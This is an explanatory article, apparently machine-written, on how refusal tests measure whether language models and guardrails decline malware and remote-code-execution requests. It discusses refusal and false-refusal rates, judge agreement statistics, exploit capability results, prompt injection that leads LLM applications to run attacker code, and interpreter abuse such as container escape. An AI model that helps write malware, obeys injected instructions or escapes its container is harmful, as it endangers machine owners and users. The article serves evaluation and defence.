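# Testing whether language models and their guardrails refuse malware and remote code execution requests

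## What does a refusal test for harmful code measure?

A refusal test for harmful code checks whether an AI system will help someone write malicious software. The tester sends the system a fixed collection of requests (the test set) and counts how many it refuses. The system's core is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which responds to text with text, including computer code. A model that programs well can therefore help criminals as well as engineers. Developers publish refusal percentages when they release a model, and academics and independent testing firms produce their own.

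Most of the requests concern malware, which is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer without its owner's consent. Some test sets add a category for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine over a network. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists many official definitions of malware, and most of them depend on purpose and permission. One common definition is software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that damages a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The same program for recording keystrokes can therefore be spyware on one laptop and a legitimate tool on another, so whoever writes a test request has to state the bad purpose or at least hint at it.

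A refusal is any response in which the system declines or blocks the request. In the broad sense, a guardrail is any safeguard that stops a model from giving harmful help, so it includes whatever produces the refusal. Many researchers use the word more narrowly. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences, uses it only for checks outside the model that inspect its inputs or outputs. A check of this kind is usually called a guardrail model if it is a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe.

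### Three layers of safeguards

In the first layer, developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Guardrail models form a second layer, which a developer can add, retrain or switch off without changing those weights. The third layer covers which customers may use a function and how the company responds to suspicious account activity.

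Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the two products in September, shows the layers unusually clearly because the products share identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, to vetted people and organisations. Fable's extra cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) and passes on anything that looks related to cyber work. A second language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the results from both stages determine whether the conversation is blocked.

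The layers can overlap. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is trained to decline a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, so information about the account changes what the model refuses. OpenAI goes further with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, only selected customers can use it, their requests must by default come from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authority to do.

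All this makes it hard to read a refusal rate without knowing which layers were switched on. Wang and colleagues put the logic formally: an attack succeeds if and only if the guardrail model lets the exchange through and the model still produces harmful content. In terms of probabilities,

$$P(\text{harmful help}) = P(\text{guardrail model allows}) \times P(\text{model helps} \mid \text{guardrail model allows}).$$

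The second factor is a conditional probability, which a test of one layer does not measure. Suppose a guardrail model misses 10 of 100 harmful requests, and the model behind it, tested alone, answers 10 of the same 100. If the two fail independently, about one of the 100 requests gets harmful help, but if both fail on the same 10, all 10 do. Some correlation seems likely, since a request that hides its purpose well hides it from both, but only a test of the two together can measure it.

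When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which responds instead. An outside tester who reads only the reply could mistake Opus 4.8's refusal or answer for Fable 5.1's. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a public index of how models handle harmful and harmless requests, deals with a related problem by separating refusals that come from the API (the interface through which programs reach a model) from refusals by the model.

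### One request, from prompt to percentage

The same Anthropic document includes a small test of Claude Code, a code agent, meaning a language model that can write, run and edit code through tools over many steps. The test set has 61 malicious requests, including requests for help with malware, for code to flood a website with traffic until it fails, and for software that monitors a person without consent.

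To test one monitoring request, the tester sends it to the model along with Claude Code's usual tools and standing instructions. The model might decline, start building the program, ask whose device this is, or write something harmless that only resembles the requested software. A judge (a person, a program or another language model) then decides whether the response was a refusal. Anthropic does not name the judge in its account of this test, which matters because whether the less clear-cut responses count as refusals depends on the judge's rule.

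A model's output varies from one run to the next, so Anthropic put each request to the model ten times, which gave 610 judgements on the 61 malicious requests. Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of these runs, or about 551, and failed to refuse in about 59. The same rate could come from six requests that got help almost every time or from all 61 requests each getting help about one time in ten. An attacker who can try again could succeed in either case, but a developer would fix the two problems differently.

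Anthropic ran this test without the additional safeguards it may apply in production. The 90.3% therefore measures trained refusal in one product's setting, and it does not mean that a tenth of malicious requests to Fable 5.1 succeed. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling of a separate test of cyber-harmful exchanges. That result is reassuring about the classifiers on those exchanges, but it does not show how often the whole product would have helped with the 61 requests.

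### The four outcomes

A system that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless to the programmers and security staff who pay for it. Anthropic's test set therefore also includes 61 requests that touch on security but that the model should help with, such as running network reconnaissance tools or analysing the results of an authorised break-in exercise. Mythos 5.1 assisted in 98.4% of those runs. The two parts of the test set give four possible outcomes, shown here with approximate counts calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

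| | System refuses | System answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful refused: about 551 | Harmful answered: about 59 |
| Legitimate request | Legitimate refused: about 10 | Legitimate answered: about 600 |

Each row yields one rate:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmful refused}}{\text{harmful refused} + \text{harmful answered}}$$

$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{legitimate refused}}{\text{legitimate refused} + \text{legitimate answered}}$$

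For Mythos 5.1 these come to 90.3% and about 1.6%, if every failure to assist was a refusal. Researchers who study guardrail models often report the same quantities under other names. Wang and colleagues use "pass guardrail rate" for the share of attacks that a guardrail model lets through, so lower is better, and "false positive rate" for the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Their "attack success rate" covers the guardrail model and the language model together, and it is the closest of these measures to what a user of the finished product would experience.

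Models that refuse more malicious requests often help with fewer legitimate ones. On the Claude Code test, Claude Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests (83.6%) than Mythos 5.1 but helped with more legitimate ones (99.7%). Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. However, models that refuse equally often can differ in how often they help. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both refused 90.7% of the malicious requests, but Mythos 5 helped with 99.0% of the legitimate ones and Sonnet 5 with 96.9%. OpenAI claims that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

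Combining the four outcomes into a single accuracy figure can be badly misleading. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 defences on 1,844 malicious and 9,543 harmless prompts of many kinds, not only about code. OpenAI's moderation service, a general content filter, caught only 17.1% of the malicious prompts but had an accuracy of 86.5%. A filter that let every prompt through would have scored 83.8%, because most of the prompts were harmless. A filter modelled on the NeMo Guardrails toolkit caught 84.7% of the malicious prompts, but its accuracy was only 67.1%. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 36% of the harmless prompts. These tools are older and their ranking has probably changed since, but accuracy can mislead in the same way on any test set with unequal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts.

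### Refusal, security flaws and the ability to attack

Two other kinds of test also go by names like "code security" or "cyber evaluation", and readers can easily mistake their results for refusal rates.

In a refusal test for harmful code, the prompt asks for malicious software and a judge decides whether the model declined. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts, distinguishes this from a vulnerability test, in which the prompt describes a routine programming task and the tester audits the resulting code for bugs that an attacker could exploit. The user in a vulnerability test means no harm and may never learn that the code is unsafe. Because the request is legitimate, a model that refused it would be failing to do its job.

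Even specialists can confuse tests for vulnerabilities with tests for malicious code. Young and Moody exclude the benchmark RealSec-bench from their review, saying it tests for vulnerabilities. But in another paper, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), they list it among the public benchmarks for malicious-code evaluation.

Capability tests measure whether a model can carry out all or part of an attack in a contained environment. In ExploitBench, one of the tests Anthropic used, the model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a program checks how far each attempt gets. In 222 of 410 attempts, Mythos 5.1 gained full control over what code runs. In a test built on Firefox, it produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, though the test environment lacked the process sandbox and other defences of the real browser.

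| Test | What the tester asks for | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Malicious software | Whether the system declines |
| Vulnerability | Ordinary software | Security flaws in the code |
| Capability | A working attack in a contained environment | How far the attack gets |

A model that refuses a task in a capability test gets the same score as one that tries and fails, so Anthropic ran its capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. It did not report separate results for Fable 5.1. Fable's classifiers fired consistently across these tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable would perform almost identically to it. The same weights can show a very high ability to attack, a trained refusal rate of about 90%, and, behind classifiers, no more offensive use than Opus 4.8, because each result measures something different.

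A refusal rate needs to be read alongside a measure of the model's capability. A weak model that agrees to every malicious request but writes programs that do not work may be less dangerous than a strong model that agrees to one request in ten. As models get better at writing malicious code, more harm is possible at the same refusal rate.

### Why code differs from other harmful text

Most harmful text does damage only if a person acts on it. Someone who reads an explanation of how an attack works must still understand it, adapt it and carry it out, whereas code may run as delivered. Young and Moody therefore distinguish requests for executable code, which they describe as asking for a "ready-to-run weapon", from requests for knowledge.

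Generated code often contains errors, and malware generally needs a target and a way onto the target's machine. If a chat model returns a faulty program, the user has to repair it, which takes some of the skill they may have hoped to do without. A code agent leaves less of this work to the user because it can run the program, read the error and try again before handing over the result.

A partial refusal may open with a warning and then supply a complete program. The warning does not change what the program does when the user runs it, but a judge who looks only for apologies would count the reply as a success for the safeguard. Testers can run the code in a contained environment to see whether it works, which they cannot do with most harmful prose. ExploitBench does this with automatic checks.

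## What counts as a malware request?

Someone can ask a model to write a working keylogger (a program that records what a person types) or to explain how keyloggers work and how attackers install them. Test sets for harmful code often contain both kinds of request without marking which is which.

A user making an executable-code request expects a script, program or other software that can run, while a user making a knowledge request expects an explanation, tutorial or plan in ordinary language. The verb is not a reliable guide, because a prompt that begins with "develop" may be a knowledge request for a plan to steal confidential data.

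Refusing a request for knowledge has different consequences from refusing a request for code. Young and Moody point out that defenders rely on open discussion of vulnerabilities and attack techniques, so a model that refuses to explain them hinders teaching and research. Knowledge requests can still be dangerous. A good plan for breaking into a particular company could do more damage than a crude program, and a user can take an explanation from one model and ask another to turn it into code. The two kinds of request are worth separating mainly for the sake of measurement.

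### Opposite models, same score

Suppose a test set has 50 executable-code requests and 50 knowledge requests. Model A refuses 45 of the code requests and 10 of the knowledge requests, while Model B refuses 10 of the code requests and 45 of the knowledge requests. Both have a refusal rate of 55%, although B writes the requested malware 40 times and A only 5 times.

The overall rate is a weighted average. If $w$ is the share of executable-code requests in the test set, and $r_c$ and $r_k$ are the refusal rates on code and knowledge requests, then

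$$R = w\,r_c + (1-w)\,r_k.$$

A reader who knows only $R$ cannot recover $r_c$ or $r_k$. The value of $w$ also depends on whoever assembled the prompts, and changing it can reverse a ranking of the models:

| Share of executable-code requests | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 76% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 80% | 76% | 34% |

Each model behaves the same way in every row. Publishing $w$ would help a little, but a reader would still need the two rates separately.

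### Sorting 3,133 prompts

In May 2026 Young and Moody published a bank of prompts sorted into the two kinds. They started with four public collections. They took 473 requests for malicious code from RMCBench and the 320 original requests, without the reworded variants, from MalwareBench, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) built to study jailbreaks. Another 1,820 came from CySecBench, a large set of cybersecurity prompts, after a keyword filter had removed most of it. The last 520 came from AdvBench, which covers harms in general, from hacking to terrorism.

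The judges were five language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. Each judge saw definitions of the two kinds of request and eight worked examples, four of each kind, and had to reply with one word, CODE or KNOWLEDGE. Each prompt received the label that at least three of the five judges chose. The judges classified the requests without answering them, and judging whether a model's response is a refusal is a separate task.

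The majority vote classified 1,618 prompts as executable-code requests and 1,515 as knowledge requests, but the proportions varied widely between datasets. Every prompt from RMCBench and MalwareBench was an executable-code request, compared with 38% of those from CySecBench and 25% of those from AdvBench. Model A from the example above would therefore score 90% on RMCBench, about 47% on the CySecBench prompts and about 38% on AdvBench, and someone who saw these scores in separate studies might think they came from three different models.

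After a final quality check, the bank contained 1,554 executable-code requests, with 388 knowledge requests for comparison.

The label describes what the user asked for, which may differ from what the model supplies. Li and colleagues grade answers on a scale that runs from irrelevant, to a basic idea, to a harmful description, to harmful code. A model asked for malware may withhold the program but still describe how it works. A test can show this if it records the form of both the request and the answer, whereas a test that only counts refusals must classify the reply as either refusal or compliance.

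### How well did the judges agree?

Young and Moody measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more judges that corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The five judges form ten pairs, and the observed agreement $P_o$ is the share of pairs that gave the same label, averaged over the prompts. That share is 1 for a unanimous prompt, 0.6 for a four-to-one split and 0.4 for a three-to-two split. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if judges assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. With two labels and a share $p$ of all votes going to CODE, $P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

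All five judges returned a usable label on 2,488 prompts. They were unanimous on 2,170 of these, split four to one on 194 and split three to two on 124, so

$$P_o = \frac{2170 \times 1 + 194 \times 0.6 + 124 \times 0.4}{2488} \approx 0.939.$$

The votes divided fairly evenly between the two labels, which puts $P_e$ at about 0.507, and

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.939 - 0.507}{1 - 0.507} \approx 0.876.$$

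The 95% confidence interval (the range of true values compatible with the result) is 0.862 to 0.888. Anything above 0.81 is "almost perfect" by a widely used convention.

That figure leaves out 645 prompts, about a fifth of the total, on which at least one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed on 430 of them. If the failures occurred mostly on harder or more offensive prompts, agreement on the remaining prompts would overstate agreement on the whole set.

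Young and Moody write that every prompt reached a three-vote majority, but their own breakdown includes some prompts on which only two judges agreed. The later version of the bank counts 98 of the original 3,133 prompts (about 3%) as ambiguous, so the claim of "zero ambiguous prompts" is doubtful.

### The expanded bank and its new panel

The same two researchers then expanded the bank to 6,675 prompts from eight collections. Most of the new prompts came from ASTRA (1,995), which often gives the requester a plausible professional reason, and Scam2Prompt (1,377), which uses ordinary developer requests. RedCode, a test for code agents, added 160, and JailbreakBench, a general jailbreak test, added 10. A second panel of five models, given the same instructions, labelled 4,748 prompts as executable-code requests and 1,923 as knowledge requests, and left four undecided.

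The researchers say the two panels had no judges in common. The panels gave the same label to 2,959 of the 3,133 shared prompts, or 94.45%. The researchers treat this agreement as their main evidence that the distinction is real and does not depend on a particular set of judges.

That description appears to be wrong. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next is in both panels, with the same identifier and hosting service. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 in the second panel is a newer version of the first panel's GLM-5, and each panel has a different OpenAI model. Only the Nvidia and DeepSeek judges came from companies that had no model in the first panel. The comparison still shows that the labels are robust to a substantial change of judges, but replacing all of them would have given stronger evidence.

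The 94.45% figure can also overstate or understate how well the panels agreed. It includes the 793 prompts from RMCBench and MalwareBench, which all ask for code, so the panels were very unlikely to disagree on them. Without these prompts, agreement falls to about 92.6%. But most of the disagreements concern the 98 prompts that the first panel had left undecided. Where both panels reached a decision, they disagreed on only 72 of 3,031 prompts (2.4%).

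Kappa fell from 0.876 to 0.767 in the expanded version. The researchers attribute this to the harder mix of prompts and say that the judges did not get worse. But the mix does not seem to explain the whole fall, because kappa also fell from 0.775 to 0.664 on the CySecBench prompts, which were the same in both versions. Nvidia's model disagreed with the others most often, and removing it raises the overall kappa to 0.832, so the choice of judges accounts for part of the fall.

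Another part of the fall in kappa comes from the formula. The expanded set has proportionally more executable-code requests, so $P_e$ rose from about 0.51 to about 0.59. If $P_e$ had not changed, the new observed agreement of 0.904 would have given a kappa of about 0.81. Roughly a third of the fall therefore comes from the more lopsided mix of labels rather than from extra disagreement.

### When kappa falls to zero

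The effect is much stronger in a collection where nearly every prompt has the same label. These are the results from the expanded version, leaving out JailbreakBench because it contributed only ten prompts:

| Collection | Prompts | Labelled executable code | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 | 320 | 98.9% | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 97.5% | −0.012 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 123 | 96.3% | 0.910 |
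| ASTRA | 1,995 | 1,993 | 92.5% | −0.020 |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 971 | 90.1% | 0.768 |
| RedCode | 160 | 160 | 85.0% | −0.081 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 702 | 83.9% | 0.664 |

Judges agreed least often on CySecBench, yet its kappa is far higher than that of MalwareBench, where they hardly ever disagreed.

RedCode shows how this happens. The judges were unanimous on 100 of its 160 prompts and split four to one on the other 60, always with the majority choosing CODE. Observed agreement is therefore

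$$P_o = \frac{100 \times 1 + 60 \times 0.6}{160} = 0.85.$$

Of the 800 votes, 740 went to CODE, so $p = 0.925$ and

$$P_e = 0.925^2 + 0.075^2 \approx 0.861.$$

Judges who voted CODE 92.5% of the time at random would agree on about 86% of pairs, slightly more than these judges did. The numerator of kappa is then negative:

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.85 - 0.861}{1 - 0.861} \approx -0.08.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, so does $P_e$, and the denominator shrinks towards zero, so a few votes can change kappa a lot. In the first version of the bank, all five judges labelled all 320 MalwareBench prompts as CODE, and Young and Moody reported a kappa of 1.000. Strictly, kappa is undefined in this case, because $P_o$ and $P_e$ both equal 1 and the formula gives 0/0. In the second version, the same prompts had a kappa of −0.006, although the published agreement implies that only about nine of the 1,600 votes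 differed from the rest.

Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. The expanded version proposes reporting observed agreement alongside kappa, or instead of it, when more than 95% or fewer than 5% of a collection's prompts have one of the labels. This avoids a misleading zero, but five judges who replied CODE to everything would have 100% observed agreement. No statistic can show whether the judges can tell the two kinds of request apart unless the collection contains a reasonable number of both.

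### Agreement is not accuracy

No human labelled any of the prompts in either version, so nobody knows how often the majority label matches the one a careful person would choose. The researchers acknowledge this and propose having two people label a sample of 300 prompts, a modest amount of work for a bank of this size.

A panel protects against mistakes that its members make independently. Suppose each of five judges is wrong on 5% of prompts. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong on about 0.1% of prompts, or roughly four of the 3,133. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 5%, or about 157 prompts, yet kappa is 1. Judges from different companies probably share fewer mistakes than judges from one company. But large language models learn from overlapping text, and these judges also used the same definition and eight examples, so a flaw in those instructions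 would affect both panels.

Giving the judges only two labels probably raised agreement too. Young and Moody tried a version with two more labels, for mixed and unclear requests, and dropped it partly because the judges agreed less. Most of the remaining disagreement was about which prompts were mixed. Some requests ask for both a program and an explanation of how to use it, and a judge with only two options has to pick one. High agreement then shows that the judges label such requests the same way, which helps keep labels consistent, but it does not show that the requests were clear.

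The bank records how the judges voted on each prompt, so a tester can drop the ones they disagreed on and see whether refusal rates change. One example is a request for a method of disguising what an application does, which three judges read as asking for a description and two as asking for code. In the expanded version, all five judges gave the same label to 77% of prompts.

The labels are probably good enough for most prompts. The definition is simple, and few people would dispute that a request for a working keylogger is a request for software. Doubts about the labels matter most for CySecBench, because the judges agreed least often on its prompts and because a researcher who wants requests for cybersecurity knowledge would look there first.

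### Software requests without malicious intent

The judges had to decide only whether a prompt asked for runnable software, not whether that software was malicious. Under their instructions, a request for a pocket calculator would also count as CODE. The bank relies on the collections that supplied the prompts to have selected malicious requests.

This causes a problem with Scam2Prompt, whose prompts are innocuous developer requests that test whether a model puts the addresses of scam websites into the code it writes. The right response is to write the code without those addresses. Yet these prompts make up 971 of the expanded bank's 4,748 executable-code requests, about a fifth. If all the other requests should be refused, a model that behaved perfectly would refuse only about 80%, while a model that also refused these innocuous requests would score 100%.

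The difficulty goes beyond one collection. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, argue that coding agents must refuse requests that would enable malicious cyber activity, but that technical detail often hides harmful intent. A request to copy files to a remote server, for example, could be for a backup tool or a program that steals data. Either way, it is a request for executable code, and a judge who looks only at the form of the output has no reason to doubt that label.

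Testers therefore need two labels for each prompt, one for the form of the expected answer and one for whether a model should refuse the prompt. The second label is harder to assign because it depends on purpose and permission, and labelers may reasonably disagree about it. The agreement figures for the first label don't show how well judges would do on the second.

### Do models treat the two kinds differently?

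Even perfect labels would not show that models respond differently to the two kinds of request. A model might refuse both at the same rate, in which case mixing them would do no harm. Young and Moody think it plausible that the two kinds trigger different refusal mechanisms, but they leave the question to a separate comparison of thirteen coding models.

That comparison does not appear to have been published yet. Young and Moody list it as a manuscript in preparation, and their paper on the prompt bank gives no refusal rates from it.

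The mix of prompts matters more for a model with a larger gap between its two refusal rates. If one test set had 30% executable-code requests and another had 70%, a model with a gap of 5 percentage points would score 2 points differently on the two. A model with a gap of 70 points would score 28 points differently, enough to make it look much safer or much less safe than its competitors.

Even if the comparison finds a gap, its cause may be hard to establish. The 388 knowledge requests that Young and Moody set aside for this comparison all come from AdvBench, while most of the executable-code requests come from cybersecurity collections. A model might treat a question about terrorism differently from a request for spyware because of the subject, regardless of whether the answer would be knowledge or code. Comparing the 388 requests with the 129 executable-code requests from AdvBench removes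 differences between collections, but the two groups may still cover different subjects.

The first version of the bank left out the 1,125 knowledge requests from CySecBench, which would have been a closer match in subject. The expanded version includes nearly all of them, so a fairer comparison is now possible. The cleanest comparison would pair requests about the same piece of malware, one for the program and one for an explanation of how it works.

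## What does remote code execution mean as a test category?

In remote code execution (RCE), an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network, without the owner's permission. Many programming mistakes can allow this, so security notices usually list RCE as the effect of a particular mistake.

This definition works well for a flaw in a web server, but it is ambiguous as a heading in a test set because it doesn't specify what anyone asked the language model to do. It fits at least three situations. In an exploit request, a user asks a model for code that breaks into someone else's machine. In an application flaw, an attacker supplies text that causes an application built on a model to run the attacker's code. In interpreter abuse, a user asks a model to run harmful code through a code interpreter or an agent's tools.

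| Situation | Who is harmed | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit request | The owner of the machine under attack | Refusal |
| Application flaw | The application's operator and its users | Secure application design |
| Interpreter abuse | The interpreter's host, and sometimes outsiders | Containment and permissions |

### Requests for exploits

Refusal, backed by guardrail models and limits on who can use a model, is the main defence its developer controls, because the developer cannot repair the victim's machine and may never learn whose it is.

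The "execution" category of CyberSecEval, a test suite from Meta, comes close to this situation. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, prepared 100 prompts for each of ten categories from ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They define execution as techniques that result in "adversary-controlled code running on a local or remote system".

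The category is broader than RCE because it includes running code on a machine the attacker already controls. It is also narrower, since ATT&CK puts the classic case of RCE, breaking in through an internet-facing application, mainly under "initial access", which is not one of the ten categories.

Searching for the phrase "remote code execution" would not fix this. One of the suite's sample prompts asks for a script that scans a network for services with RCE vulnerabilities, which fits "discovery" better because the task is to find targets. A request for a working exploit, on the other hand, may never mention RCE.

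The seven models in the original study helped with attacks 52% of the time on average. They helped least with execution and evasion (hiding on a compromised system), and most with discovery and reconnaissance. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to models helping more when a request could have an innocent purpose. When the team tested newer models in March and April 2024, average compliance had fallen to 28% and the gap between the two pairs of categories had shrunk from 34 percentage points to 10, but the order was the same. All these models are now long out of date. If the pattern still holds, an RCE category full of openly hostile requests will produce a higher refusal rate than one full of scanning tasks.

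The results also mix code with knowledge, because the judge could count useful guidance as help even if the model wrote no program.

### Flaws in applications built on models

*Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, lists "RCE Attacks" as a separate risk and illustrates it with a web application that solves maths problems. The user types a problem in ordinary language, the model writes code to solve it, and the application runs the code and returns the result. An attacker can word the input so that the model writes harmful code, and the application will run that too because it wrongly trusts whatever the model writes.

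This has happened in real software. *Agent Audit* (2026), which presents a tool for finding security problems in agents, cites a 2023 vulnerability in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The vulnerability was in LangChain's maths component and allowed arbitrary code execution.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, find that the model usually passes the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's text, such as one that runs system commands, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. They tested seven models in an application they built, using a related flaw in which the attacker makes a server send network requests. The experiment therefore supports the general account but gives no success rate for RCE.

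The person typing the prompt may not be the attacker. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, describes attackers who try to take over the host by hiding instructions in material that the model reads. It also describes users who copy text from a malicious website and paste it into a model without knowing that it contains hidden instructions.

Refusing in such a case would protect the machine but deny an innocent user help. The best response is to do the user's task and ignore the hidden instructions. A judge who can only choose between "refused" and "answered" can't give credit for that.

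Some of these flaws are in ordinary software around the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities in systems that use language models and examines how well models can repair them. It cites an RCE flaw in vLLM, a program for running models. The flaw is in the code that reads tool calls from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, so training Qwen3-Coder to refuse more requests would not fix it.

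*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) cites research that found tens of thousands of agents exposed online and open to RCE. The defences that *LLM in the Middle* recommends are mostly standard security practice: distrusting all incoming data, giving applications as few permissions as possible, installing updates, isolating the environment where code runs, and monitoring it for attacks. An operator could do all of this without changing the model's refusal rate.

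Research on remote code execution (RCE) flaws in applications built on language models has mostly been separate from research on refusal. For example, Young and Moody excluded LLMSmith, a method for finding these flaws, from their review of malicious-code test sets because its developers released no set of refusal prompts with it.

### Harmful code in an interpreter

A company that hosts a code interpreter lets strangers run code on its machines, so literal RCE is part of the service. The harm starts when the code escapes its container, uses up resources that others need, or attacks someone else from inside. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats container escape and the injection of malicious code into an agent as separate vulnerabilities. Attackers can escape through badly configured containers or through capabilities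 that the interpreter leaves available.

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, introduced 500 prompts for interpreter abuse, 100 in each of five groups.

| Group | What the user wants the code to do | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Container escape | Reach files or run commands outside the container | Host |
| Privilege escalation | Gain the powers of a more trusted account | Host |
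| Post-exploitation | Keep running after a restart, or pursue further aims after a break-in | Host |
| Reflected attack | Attack other systems from the interpreter | Outsiders |
| Social engineering | Create or send messages that deceive people | Outsiders |

Young and Moody's review lists some different groups, including leaks of sensitive information, which do not match the original paper.

Models complied with 35% of the requests on average. The paper's introduction gives a range of 13% to 47% for individual models, but its conclusion gives the same range for a separate test of prompt injection, so the range is less certain than the average.

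Bhatt and colleagues used a judge model to assess whether the generated code complied with the request, without connecting the tested models to a working interpreter. This was safer than running the code and took fewer resources. The 35% therefore measures how often the models complied with requests for such code, not how many containers would have failed. Some of the published examples are ordinary requests for attack scripts with an opening sentence about a code interpreter, and could also appear in a test of exploit requests. *RedCode* (2024) has separate parts for running risky code and for writing malware.

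Bhatt and colleagues say a secure container should come first, with refusal as an additional layer. Refusal probably adds most in the two groups that target outsiders. A good container stops an escape even if the model attempts one. But a program that sends fraudulent emails may need only the network access the interpreter already has, so it can do harm without escaping. The host could block that access, but some legitimate tasks would then fail.

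### CIRCLE

In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) tested seven models from OpenAI and Google and let them run the code they wrote. The test set, CIRCLE, contains 1,260 prompts for tasks that could exhaust an interpreter's processor time, memory or disk space. Exhausting these resources is closer to denial of service than to taking over a machine.

Sixty of the prompts are "direct", with 20 for each resource. The other 1,200 are "indirect" prompts, for which Chua combined another 60 tasks with 20 cover stories, such as calibrating a system under load. Young and Moody describe the prompts as handcrafted, but according to the original paper, OpenAI's o3-pro helped generate them before they were manually reviewed.

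A judge model, GPT-4.1, sorted each response into one of six outcomes. The table shows three of them and the sum of the last two. In the other three, the tested model asked for details, suggested something safer or wrote code that did not do the task.

| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Timed out | Completed or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% | 84.9% |
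| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 60.7% |

The three models that refused most often were also the three that most often completed the task or ran out of time trying. GPT-4.1 refused far less often than o4-mini, but it asked for details in 18.5% of cases and wrote inadequate code in another 18.7%. Ranking these models by refusal rate would put o4-mini first for safety, although it completed more of the risky tasks than any other model.

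The timeouts are hard to interpret because a timeout could mean that the provider's limit stopped a wasteful program, in which case the containment worked, or that a program kept the machine busy for minutes. Google documented a 30-second limit for its interpreter, and Chua thinks this contributed to the high number of timeouts for Gemini models.

The low refusal rates may be less alarming than they look. Chua describes the direct prompts as explicitly malicious, but the published example is a request to run a repetitive data-processing task for a couple of minutes, with no stated bad purpose. An engineer might send the same request to measure a machine's speed. Interpreters of this kind also typically limit memory to one or two gigabytes and have no network connection. If those limits hold, the task uses some of the provider's computing time and does little other damage.

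Chua also concludes that indirect prompts substantially weaken models' defences, but the evidence is thin. In the main comparison, direct prompts led to more completed tasks (25.0%, against 16.0% for indirect prompts) and fewer timeouts (6.7% against 29.3%). These figures appear to describe only Gemini 2.0 Flash. The direct and indirect prompts also contain different tasks, so the indirect prompts' cover stories may not explain the difference.

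GPT-4.1 refused only 0.5% of the prompts, or about six of 1,260. Even if all six were direct prompts, it refused only 10% of the direct prompts, so there was hardly any resistance to weaken. These results are from 2025 and cover models that their developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often current models refuse.

### One request, several labels

A single attack often involves both malware, which is a kind of software, and remote code execution (RCE), which is something that happens to a machine. For example, an attacker may use an exploit to run code on a server and then install a backdoor, a program that provides continuing access. The backdoor lets the attacker run more code remotely.

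A request for a program that lets the user send commands to a distant computer without its owner noticing could fit several categories. A labeller who focuses on what the attacker gains would call it RCE, while one who focuses on the type of program would call it malware, and more specifically a remote-access trojan. Someone using ATT&CK could choose "execution", "persistence" or "command and control", depending on which part of the request stood out. If the user didn't mention hiding the program from the owner, the request could be for a normal remote-support tool.

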